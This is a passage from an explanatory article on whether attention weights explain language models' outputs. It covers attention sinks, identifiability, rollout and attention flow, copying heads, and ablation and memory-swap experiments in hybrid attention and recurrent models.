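Cunningham and Cirone tested their measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every layer, they ranked the tokens, set the transformed vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. On maths word problems, contribution weights identified both the important and the dispensable tokens better than the alternatives in every model and at every removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst, weight times length did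 better, and adding direction brought the largest improvement.

They also calculated how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor explains. The table gives the share of variance (R²) for LLaMA-3.1-8B on web text:

| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Weight × direction | 0.61 | 0.83 |
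| Relative length × direction | 0.73 | 0.02 |

The attention weight explains almost none of the variation in how much the first token adds, and a little under half of it for later tokens. The measure partly guarantees that direction will matter, because it compares each vector with an output that the vector helped to produce, and a vector that dominates the sum will point roughly the same way as the sum. The removal tests are therefore better evidence for the measure. But like Serrano and Smith's erasures, they remove hidden states inside the model, so they do not show which words in the text mattered.

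In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 0.71 of the attention on average and had a contribution weight of 0.14. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.63 and 0.24. The paper gives the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model as for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.

A model may need its sink even when the sink contributes little. Cunningham and Cirone exempted sinks from their main removal tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed too, deleting tokens in order of attention weight made the models collapse at once. They attribute this to the direction of the sink's vector. The other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with each other, so many tiny weights can add up to an unwanted component in their shared direction. The sink's vector tends to point away from them, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so it cancels some of that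 component.

Shrinking the first token's vector towards zero in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. This is good evidence that the sink does something useful, but it doesn't establish that the opposing direction is the reason, because shrinking a vector to zero removes both its length and its direction. Rotating the vector while keeping its length fixed would show the effect of direction alone.

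### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that when a text is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same head output. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights that gave nearly the same prediction, but here the head's output vector is identical, so the difference in weights cannot affect any later layer.

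The proof compares the number of weights with the number of conditions they must satisfy. To keep the output unchanged, new weights have to reproduce every entry of the head's output before the final matrix maps it to the full vector. BERT's heads have 64 such entries, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 adds one more condition. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights, so the weights can change in at least 128 − 65 = 63 independent directions without affecting the output. With 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 such directions. The weights must also stay non-negative. They do for a small enough step in any of these directions, because softmax weights are all above zero.

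A head with two entries and four positions is enough to show this. All three sets of weights below give the output (0.5, 0.5):

| Value vector | First set | Second set | Third set | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows effective attention, the remedy Brunner and colleagues propose. They compute it by subtracting from the weights the component that has no effect on the output. It is the same for all three sets of weights, and it is zero at the position whose vector is zero. Its values need not sum to 1, and some can be negative.

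In BERT, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. In effective attention, the large weights on the separator token in the middle layers disappear, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

But effective attention is a questionable account of what a head did. In the third set of weights above, the position with the vector (1, 1) has zero weight but gets the highest effective attention. The measure finds the smallest weights that would produce the same output, and these may fall on positions to which the head gave no weight.

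The proof shows that nobody can work out the attention weights from the output. This is a smaller problem for attention as an explanation than it first appears, because researchers can read the weights the model computes. But the proof does refute the stronger claim that the output required those particular weights.

Two replies narrow the result further. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues left out how a head computes its weights from queries and keys, and finds that identifiability depends heavily on the size of the key vectors once this step is included. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, efficient attention, that removes the ambiguity and still gives non-negative weights that sum to 1.

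### What gradients and deletions add to the weight

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) mathematically compares attention with post-hoc explanations, which analyse a trained model using methods such as gradients and word deletion. Cunningham and Cirone cite it among papers arguing that attention weights alone give an incomplete account.

Take a classifier with a single attention layer, a constant query and no encoder. As before, let sᵢ be the attention score of word i and uᵢ the final score the classifier would give if that word had all the weight. The final score F is then the weighted average of the uᵢ. Its gradient with respect to the word's vector is

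αᵢ × [gradient of uᵢ + (uᵢ − F) × gradient of sᵢ]

The first term in the brackets is the word's effect through its value, and the second is its effect through the weights. A heat map of the attention weights shows neither effect. As with the earlier formula for deleting a word, a weight close to zero normally means a small effect, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect.

This small case is the most favourable one for using attention weights as explanations, because each vector represents one word. In a stack of layers, a small weight no longer shows that a word had little influence on the output, since the word's information can reach the output through other positions.

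### Mixed states in later layers

An attention weight in a transformer's first layer multiplies a vector that represents a single word, but in every later layer it multiplies a vector that mixes information from several words. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 pairs of sentences with an average of 58 tokens. They computed how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input word, and expressed each word's influence as a share of the total.

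The word at the same position had a median share of only 30.6% after the first layer, and this fell to 14.4% after six layers and 10.7% after all twelve. An even split over 58 tokens would give each token 1.7%, so a word still contributes far more at its own position than an average word does. But in the last two layers, some other word had the largest share in 30% of the hidden states.

Brunner and colleagues also found that a simple learned mapping identified the word a last-layer state belonged to in 93% of cases. The two results are compatible because a state can consist mostly of context and still clearly identify its own word, much like Tutek and Šnajder's hidden states after they attached the original word vectors. A last-layer weight on "film" therefore shows only that the head read the state at that position.

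### Rollout and attention flow

If each layer's weights describe a step in the mixing, combining the steps might show where the information came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to combine them. Both treat the model as a network of connections between positions in neighbouring layers and account for the residual connection, which adds each layer's input back to its output.

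Attention rollout multiplies the layers' weights together. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual recipe: average the weights A over all heads, mix them half and half with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply the results from the first layer to the last:

rollout = (½Aₗ + ½I) × … × (½A₂ + ½I) × (½A₁ + ½I)

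Attention flow treats the same connections as pipes, with the attention weights as their capacities. It computes the largest possible flow between an input word and a position in a later layer, given that each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

Imagine a two-layer model that reads "tedious film" and then an end marker, where it makes its prediction. In the first layer, "film" gives "tedious" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the end marker gives "film" 0.9 and itself 0.1. After the averaging with the identity matrix, the connection from the end marker to "film" has a strength of 0.45, and the one from "film" to "tedious" 0.4. Rollout multiplies these and gives "tedious" 0.18. Flow takes the smaller one and gives it 0.40:

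| Measure at the end marker | "tedious" | "film" | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Attention flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Both methods recover the indirect route from "tedious", which the last layer's weights do not show at all. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), both methods also agree better with gradient measures than raw attention does. Flow requires far more computation than rollout, growing with the fourth power of the text's length rather than the square. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

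Combining attention across layers doesn't fix the problems within each layer. Rollout ignores the transformed vectors, so it counts an attention sink at its full weight. It also assumes that the residual connection is equally strong everywhere, and it averages heads that do different things. Its scores are the same whichever of the model's possible answers is being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of attention patterns, not as a history of the hidden states.

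Sinks make rollout particularly unsuitable for language models that read from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout passes to it stays there. If the first token receives 0.71 of the attention in each layer, as it does on average in LLaMA-3.1-8B, then rollout moves about 35% of the share still on other tokens to the first token at every layer. After ten of the model's 32 layers, only about 1% is left for all the other tokens together.

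### Finding the source of an answer

Tests on language models support this. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in a short passage, and checked whether several methods ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage. Their own method, MACS, takes the largest weight that any head gives a passage token in each layer, mixes it with a fixed minimum, and multiplies the results across layers. The minimum prevents a zero weight in one layer from reducing the token's whole score to zero. For example, if each mixed value is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the largest weight, a token with a largest weight of 0.5 in both of two layers scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18.

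They compared MACS with rollout, with AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time and observes the change in the output, and with AttnLRP, which traces the output back through every layer by fixed rules. The second column of results measures faithfulness. It compares how well the model's answer survives when the lowest-ranked tokens are hidden first and when the highest-ranked ones are:

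| Method | Ranks the answer's tokens highly | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was hardly better than chance at finding the answer. In *AtMan*'s own test on similar questions, its average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. MACS uses only attention weights and was about as faithful as AttnLRP, so the use of attention weights does not itself explain rollout's poor results.

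MACS probably outperforms rollout mainly because it measures attention directly from the latest position to the passage in every layer, while rollout traces everything through intermediate positions, where the sink can absorb it. Lan and colleagues credit much of MACS's success to taking the strongest head, but averaging the heads instead lowered the score only from 0.601 to 0.570, still almost four times rollout's.

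The first column of results is weaker evidence than the second. Methods score well in it by highlighting the place where a person would look for the answer, which tests plausibility. It also uses each method's best moment during the response, chosen with knowledge of the correct answer. The questions favour attention, because the model can answer them by copying. These results don't show that MACS would explain a judgement or a summary equally well.

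Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn from examples how much each attention head should count, instead of combining the heads by a fixed rule. They delete parts of the context, record how the model's response changes, and fit a weight for each head so that the combined attention predicts those changes. They report that this method is about as reliable as methods that need many deletions for every new response, and requires much less computation. It seems sounder than averaging the heads, because it uses evidence about which heads matter. However, that evidence comes from the deletions, and the attention weights alone would not show which heads to trust.

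### Whether behaviour follows the weights

If average attention to a group of words matters, increasing it should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers believe help a model carry context forward. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head. The largest constant raised the average weight on them by 16 to 24%.

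GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer distances. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse by up to 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it only twice and call the result preliminary.

The paper concludes that average attention describes what a model is doing without causing it. The result supports this, but the test was milder than it sounds. The highest setting should multiply a lightly weighted token's weight by up to 7.4, so an increase of 16 to 24% is surprisingly small. The paper confirms this increase only at a distance of 5 tokens, while most of the cases where no effect appeared were at longer distances.

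A second experiment gives clearer evidence that average attention weight can fail to indicate whether a model can find a fact. Dangal and Shakya gave the models four facts about invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. In OPT-1.3B, the average attention weight was 82% lower at a distance of 80 tokens than at a distance of 5, yet the success rate rose from 36% at a distance of 10 to 84% at a distance of 80. Distance itself may not have caused the improvement, because the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

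Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found a case where average attention tracks errors. They told ten language models things like "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes, but the models often said no when X was false. For false claims, the models gave the claim a larger share of attention when answering wrongly than when answering correctly. The difference appeared in all ten models and was significant in nine, even after allowing for the length of the claim.

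The attention weights in these heat maps show that the model drew on the false claim, but not how it used the claim. The other evidence suggests that the model was checking whether the claim was true when it should have reported what the user had said. When Nguyen and Salim instructed the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief. A reader who saw only the heat maps might conclude instead that the claim had misled the model.

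Nguyen and Salim then reduced the attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes. Attention to the claim was therefore one cause of the errors in this model. In the nine others, the effect was small, mixed or absent, although most of them showed the same correlation. This shows that a difference in attention that reliably accompanies an error can cause it in one model and have little effect in another.

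### Heads with a known job

The best evidence that attention weights can explain a language model's output comes from individual heads that copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Sandra Kowalski" and later "Sandra" again, an induction head at the second "Sandra" puts its attention weight on "Kowalski" and raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next.

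Copying "Kowalski" after the second "Sandra" takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends one position back, so the hidden state at "Kowalski" includes the information that the previous word was "Sandra". At the second "Sandra", the later head attends to the position with that information and copies the word there. The mechanism relies on mixing information between positions, but only in a way that the researchers can specify. The weight on "Kowalski" shows which word the later head copied, and the earlier head explains why the later one attended to that position.

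Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, in which only the repetition makes the next token predictable. Removing these heads from small models considerably reduced the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues describe most of their evidence for large models as correlational.

Retrieval heads do a similar job over long distances. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They gave a head a high score if its largest attention weight fell on a word in the hidden sentence while the model was writing that word. Fewer than 5% of heads scored well. When the researchers switched these heads off, the models stopped finding the sentence and often made up an answer. Switching off the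 same number of other heads had little effect.

These weights support a much more precise claim than a heat map does. For a copying head, the position with the largest weight predicts a particular next word, and anyone can check whether the model produces it. The head's value and output matrices pass on the identity of the word at that position. This answers the objection that a weight doesn't describe the vector it multiplies. Removing the head, and comparing the effect with that of removing other heads, tests whether the model needed it.

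Averaging over heads destroys this information. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and one of them gives the word it is copying a weight of 0.9 while the others give that word 0.001 each. The word's average weight is then 0.0019. An irrelevant word that gets 0.002 from every head would look slightly more important, and a sink with an average of 0.7 would look far more important than either. Many of the other heads may also have patterns that hardly depend on the text, like most of those that Hassid and colleagues replaced with constants in RoBERTa.

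Copying is a narrow task, however. When a model classifies a review or compares two arguments, the output may contain no repeated word that would confirm what an attention head was doing. A researcher then has to find out what information the head passes on, and how later layers use it, before using the head's weights to explain the answer.

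## Removing attention or recurrence from hybrid language models

Copying is also the task on which attention and recurrence differ most. Many current language models contain both, so researchers can disable either one in a trained model and see which abilities the model loses. In these experiments, attention does nearly all the copying of facts from the text. Recurrent layers help determine which fact attention looks up and, in most of the models tested, the language of the answer.

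### Two memories in one model

When a language model generates text, its attention layers use the keys and values of earlier positions. These don't change once computed, so the model stores them in a KV cache, which grows with every token. A recurrent layer keeps only a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer in different ways. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for every attention layer, and Jamba has seven (Mamba, whose updates depend on the input). Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side in the same layer.

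Hybrid models combine attention and recurrent layers mainly for efficiency. Somvanshi and colleagues report that Jamba-1.5's cache takes 9 GB for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 GB for a transformer of similar class. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers outperformed both attention-only and recurrent-only models. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that recurrent layers track a changing situation efficiently while attention retrieves details that are hard to compress into a fixed-size state.

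Hybrids also allow a better-controlled test than comparing separately trained networks, as researchers did with encoders in 2019. A hybrid's attention and recurrence are trained together, and information about the earlier text can reach a later position only through the attention cache or the recurrent state. An experimenter can save both, erase one, and let the model continue.

### Copying and recall in pure models

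Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a recurrent model cannot reliably copy random strings that contain more information than its state can hold. After reading a string, the model has only its state to work from. If the state can take |S| different values, the model can produce at most |S| different copies. There are Dᴸ strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols, so

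share of strings copied correctly ≤ |S| / Dᴸ

A 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, and there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so a model with this state can copy at most 5.8% of them. To copy even half of all strings of length L from an alphabet of D letters, the state needs about L log₂ D bits, which grows in proportion to the length. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

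Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but their experiments suggest that recurrent models fail well before they run out of room. When they trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the recurrent models' accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while one transformer still copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

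The transformer seems to copy by searching the original string for the last few letters it produced and outputting the letter that comes next, much as an induction head does. Its accuracy dropped when the string contained the same sequence of five or more letters twice, because the search then had two possible matches.

In another test, models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. On strings longer than those in training, recurrent models performed poorly when they received the sequence after the string, but perfectly when they received it first. This agrees with the earlier argument that a recurrence can replace attention if the query arrives before the text.

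Jelassi and colleagues found the same weakness in models pretrained on ordinary text. They gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models generally predict text slightly better than transformers of the same size.

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this weakness matters for ordinary language modelling. After one mention of "Tim Rice", a model should predict "Rice" the next time it reads "Tim". They isolated the tokens that complete a repeated pair like this, leaving out pairs common enough for the model to have memorised in training. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between transformers and models built from gated convolutions, which mix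 positions in proportions that do not depend on the text. On these tokens, a 70-million-parameter transformer did better than a gated-convolution model 20 times its size.

They then added attention to three layers of a convolutional model and varied where it applied. The table gives perplexities for models of about 360 million parameters, where lower is better:

| Model | All tokens | Repeated pairs |
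|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With attention at every position | 8.59 | 1.95 |
| With attention only at tokens seen before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| With attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 |

Attention at the repeated tokens was enough to bring the model close to the transformer, while attention at random positions didn't help. This is good evidence that a language model needs input-dependent attention specifically for recall, and only in a few layers.

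Recurrent layers have improved since then, and their updates now usually depend on the input, but Somvanshi and colleagues still rank them below attention on exact retrieval. The weakness of purely recurrent models doesn't show which layers do the retrieval in a hybrid, where the recurrent layers might learn to do a little of it or attention might do all of it.

### Switching off attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested this in three hybrids: Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which has two recurrent layers for each attention layer. They hid a sentence about things to do in San Francisco in a collection of essays and asked each model to find it. When they set the output of every attention head to zero while the models wrote their answers, all three scored 0%.

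They then repeated the essays and the question in the prompt, so that the recurrent layers had already processed the question before the second copy of the essays. In principle, a recurrent layer could then pick out the sentence, but the models still scored zero. This suggests that they failed because the recurrent layers had never learned to retrieve the sentence, rather than because the layers' states were too small to hold it.

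Michalak and Abreu kept only the heads whose attention weights were most concentrated, reselecting them as the model ran. In Jamba, 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%, were enough for near-perfect retrieval. The exact threshold is uncertain because the paper gives both six and four heads as the point where Jamba collapses. The 15% figure also doesn't fit every model. The larger RecurrentGemma got gradually worse as heads were removed and failed completely with 2 of its 16 left.

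The same paper concludes that attention specialises in retrieval, while the recurrent layers provide general language ability. The evidence is mixed. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a collection of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With five attention heads per layer, it lost 6 points on MMLU. Michalak and Abreu argue that harder tasks need retrieval. This is plausible for MMLU, because the model has to match its answer to one of the letters in the prompt, but they did not test it separately.

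Their most relevant experiment for explanation changed the attention weights themselves. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, they altered the weights only while the model was writing its answer:

| Attention weights during the answer | Retrieval score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.3% |
| Zero on the hidden sentence | 3.7% |
| Zero on everything else | 85.7% |
| Zero on everything else, and equal within the hidden sentence | 3.7% |

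The unchanged model did badly, so the exact percentages are hard to interpret. But the last two rows differ only in how the weight is divided among the words of the hidden sentence. Michalak and Abreu noticed that the largest weight fell on the word the model was about to write, as it does in retrieval heads. Equal weights remove the information about which word comes next. A heat map averaged over the whole answer would remove it too, although it would still highlight the right sentence.

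### Switching off recurrence

*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) disabled the attention and recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 in turn and measured the increase in negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gives the correct words less probability. On questions that required retrieval, disabling attention raised it by 5.3, more than disabling recurrence did. On books, disabling recurrence had the larger effect, an increase of 1.3.

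The result for books is partly due to Qwen3.5 having three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, since disabling most of the layers that combine positions would probably damage any network. The retrieval result is more impressive because removing the attention layers, only a quarter of the layers that combine positions, did more harm than removing the other three quarters. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) adds a useful control by comparing small hybrids with a pure transformer from the same model family, to separate the effects of mixing the two mechanisms from those of damaging a deep network.

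### Keeping one memory and erasing the other

Disabling a layer also stops it from processing the question. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) avoids this by erasing a memory instead. The model first reads a context normally. The experimenters then erase either the cache or the recurrent state, keep the other, and let the model process the question with all its layers working. Any information the model still has about the context must come from the memory they kept.

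They used four simple tasks because ordinary benchmarks mix several abilities. In two of them, the model had to find the value for a key in a small dictionary or the item at a given position in a list. In the third, the context told the model to answer only in a certain language, and an English question followed. In the fourth, the context described a persona, such as a pirate, and another language model judged whether the answer fitted it. The table gives the scores:

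| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a key | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Item at a position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The cache alone preserved 64% to 98% of full accuracy on the retrieval tasks, and the recurrent state alone preserved none. On the language task, the models scored 0.70 and 0.79 with the state alone and about 0.01 with the cache alone. With only the cache, the model answered in English even though the instruction "Answer only in French" was still in the cache.

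In a further test, the larger Qwen3.5-9B had to name the language it was required to use. With only the cache, it gave the language's English name in 90% of cases and the name in the language itself in 5%. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name in 10% and the name in the language itself in 95%. So the cache held enough information for the model to report the instruction but not enough to make the model follow it. The pattern was weaker in Falcon-H1-3B.

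The recurrent state also kept some information about individual words. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had appeared. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered yes for 98% of words on the list, but it also answered yes for 87% of related words that were not on the list and 10% of unrelated ones. The state seems to have preserved the topic of the list without the exact words, which would explain why it was useless for exact retrieval.

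A score of zero for the recurrent state could also come from a software fault. Afendulev and colleagues found that many public implementations silently ignore a restored state if the question arrives all at once. The model then behaves as if it had no context, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that recurrence carries no information. The researchers checked that restoring the state changed the model's outputs before they recorded results. The language scores are further evidence that the state reached the models, because they could not have followed the instruction without it.

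The division was less clear in the larger Falcon-H1 models. The 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 scored 0.25 on the language task with the cache alone and 0.41 with the state alone. On the persona task, it scored higher with the cache (0.33) than with the state (0.18). The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still scored far higher with the state on both tasks. Falcon-H1 puts attention and recurrence in the same layer, which may allow attention to take over more of the recurrent layers' role, but the experiments do not establish this.

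### Swapping the memories

Erasing either the cache or the recurrent state puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, where the two develop together. The model might then fail because one is suddenly empty, even if the other contains the necessary information. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights set by hand.

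Researchers tested whether a hybrid model's cache and recurrent state do different jobs by combining memories from two contexts. Each context had its own language instruction and its own dictionary, with the same keys but different values. They gave the model the cache from the first context and the recurrent state from the second, then asked for the value of a key. If the two memories do different jobs, the answer should contain the first context's value in the second context's language.

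The answer took its value from the cache and its language from the state in every case in the two smaller Qwen3.5 models, and in 99% of cases in Falcon-H1-3B. In the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, only 71% to 72% of answers met both conditions, because the language sometimes didn't match the state. In all nine models tested, the value came from the cache in at least 99% of cases.

The swap is a better test than erasure because both memories come from processing text normally and neither is empty. The combination is still artificial, since the model would never produce these two memories from one text. But the model gave fluent answers with the predicted value and language, and it should have given poor ones if the mismatch had only disrupted it. The swap shows which memory determines each property when the two conflict, though the other memory may also contain information about that property.

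### Recurrent layers carry the key

A question may require two steps to answer. In a story where the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must work out the intermediate key, "Alice", before it can look up "garden". In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied where this key appears and which layers turn it into an answer.

They took the hidden state at the last token of one story and copied it into the same layer of a model reading another story. In the first story, the ball's owner is Alice and she is in the office. The second story has different locations, arranged so that each kind of information in the copied state favours a different answer:

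| Information in the copied state | Answer it should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key "Alice", not yet looked up | Garden |
| The position of the fact in the list | Kitchen |
| None of these (for comparison) | Hall |

Repeating this at every layer shows when the key becomes available and when the answer replaces it. In all twelve models that Kale and colleagues tested, the effect of the key was strongest just before a layer with attention and fell after that layer, while the effect of the answer rose. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with 24 recurrent layers and 4 attention layers, the attention layers accounted for 95% of that rise. Changing the outputs of eight attention heads reproduced nearly all of the copied key's effect.

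The recurrent layers helped to deliver the key. Kale and colleagues identified the recurrent layers that contributed most and replaced their outputs with those from a run in which the key was "Bob". The model then became less likely to look up Alice and more likely to look up Bob. Replacing the outputs of other recurrent layers also made the model more likely to look up Bob, by almost as much in Nemotron-H, but hardly less likely to look up Alice. This is stronger evidence that the model needs the selected layers to look up Alice than that only those layers can redirect it to Bob.

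### Whether recurrence retrieves anything

Michalak and Abreu conclude that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Kale and colleagues found an exception in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. These layers cannot pass a key on to attention. The team ran the model on a story that put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, but replaced these layers' memories with memories from a text that swapped the two locations.

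In four of seven hybrids, this moved the answer towards the kitchen. It multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by smaller factors, down to about 1.3, in the other three. In Nemotron-H it did so in all 200 stories. Swapping the locations of two people the question wasn't about multiplied the odds by only 1.06. The recurrent layers were therefore retrieving a particular person's location, not just responding to a changed memory.

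The effect is usually too small to change the answer. Suppose attention has given "garden" a lead of 4 over "kitchen" in the final scores, or odds of about 55 to 1. Multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 reduces that to about 20 to 1, so the model still answers "garden". When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories where the top answer was the location in the altered memory rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in the weakest of the four models.

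This largely reconciles the findings. Michalak and Abreu scored the text the model wrote, and Afendulev and colleagues counted exact answers. A recurrent layer can considerably raise the probability of the right word and still score zero on such a test. The recurrent layers also received different information in these experiments. Kale and colleagues preserved the original computation, in which attention had already helped identify the key as "Alice". With attention disabled or its cache erased, the later recurrent layers may never receive a usable key.

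The result also depends on the model. Kale and colleagues found no such retrieval in three hybrids. Their finding for one of these, the larger RecurrentGemma, agrees with Michalak and Abreu's. RecurrentGemma's recurrent state, unlike Mamba-2's, has no table of keys and values to search. But the other two hybrids have Mamba-2 layers and showed no effect either. One of them is the parent of a smaller model that did show the effect, so architecture alone doesn't determine whether recurrent layers learn to retrieve. Nemotron-H retrieved places but not numbers. The safest conclusion is that hybrids rely on attention for exact retrieval, while recurrent layers in some of them make a small contribution.

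### How recurrence builds the query

Recurrent layers can strongly affect retrieval without storing the retrieved fact. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B read a dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and then a question about one key. The answer first became available at one attention layer, the "reader". Zeng and colleagues examined the block of three recurrent layers just before it.

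They copied this block's output at the last position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, leaving the second prompt's dictionary and question unchanged. In 99% of cases, the model gave the value for the first prompt's key, and the reader's attention moved to that key's entry. Copying only the block's recurrent state had the same effect, so the state evidently recorded which key the question was about.

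An attention weight depends on a query and a key, and the recurrent block could have changed either. Zeng and colleagues computed the reader's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The reader still gave the correct entry the most attention in all the prompts when the keys were replaced, but in only about half when the query was. The block therefore mainly builds the query.

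In their cache-only test, Afendulev and colleagues erased what the recurrent layers remembered of the context, but those layers still processed the question and could build a query from it. The result therefore doesn't show that attention can retrieve without recurrent layers. When Zeng and colleagues removed just the first recurrent layer and left every attention layer intact, accuracy fell to 0.05 or less in the models they studied. That layer seems to do something simpler than remembering, though, because they could replace the first block of Qwen3.5-9B with a fixed linear transformation of each token and still get perfect retrieval.

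Removing the block before the reader gave a more surprising result. The reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly, because later attention layers found the entry instead. Its preference for the correct answer over an alternative fell by about half. The next table compares removing these query-building blocks with copying their outputs in several sizes of Qwen3.5. The two largest models have several such blocks, which the experimenters removed or copied together:

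| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B, with 3B active per token | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Copying these blocks' outputs redirected nearly every answer in the 27-billion-parameter model, even though removing the blocks had little effect. A model can have a backup for a component that normally determines what it does, so removal alone can make that component look irrelevant.

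### What an attention map leaves out

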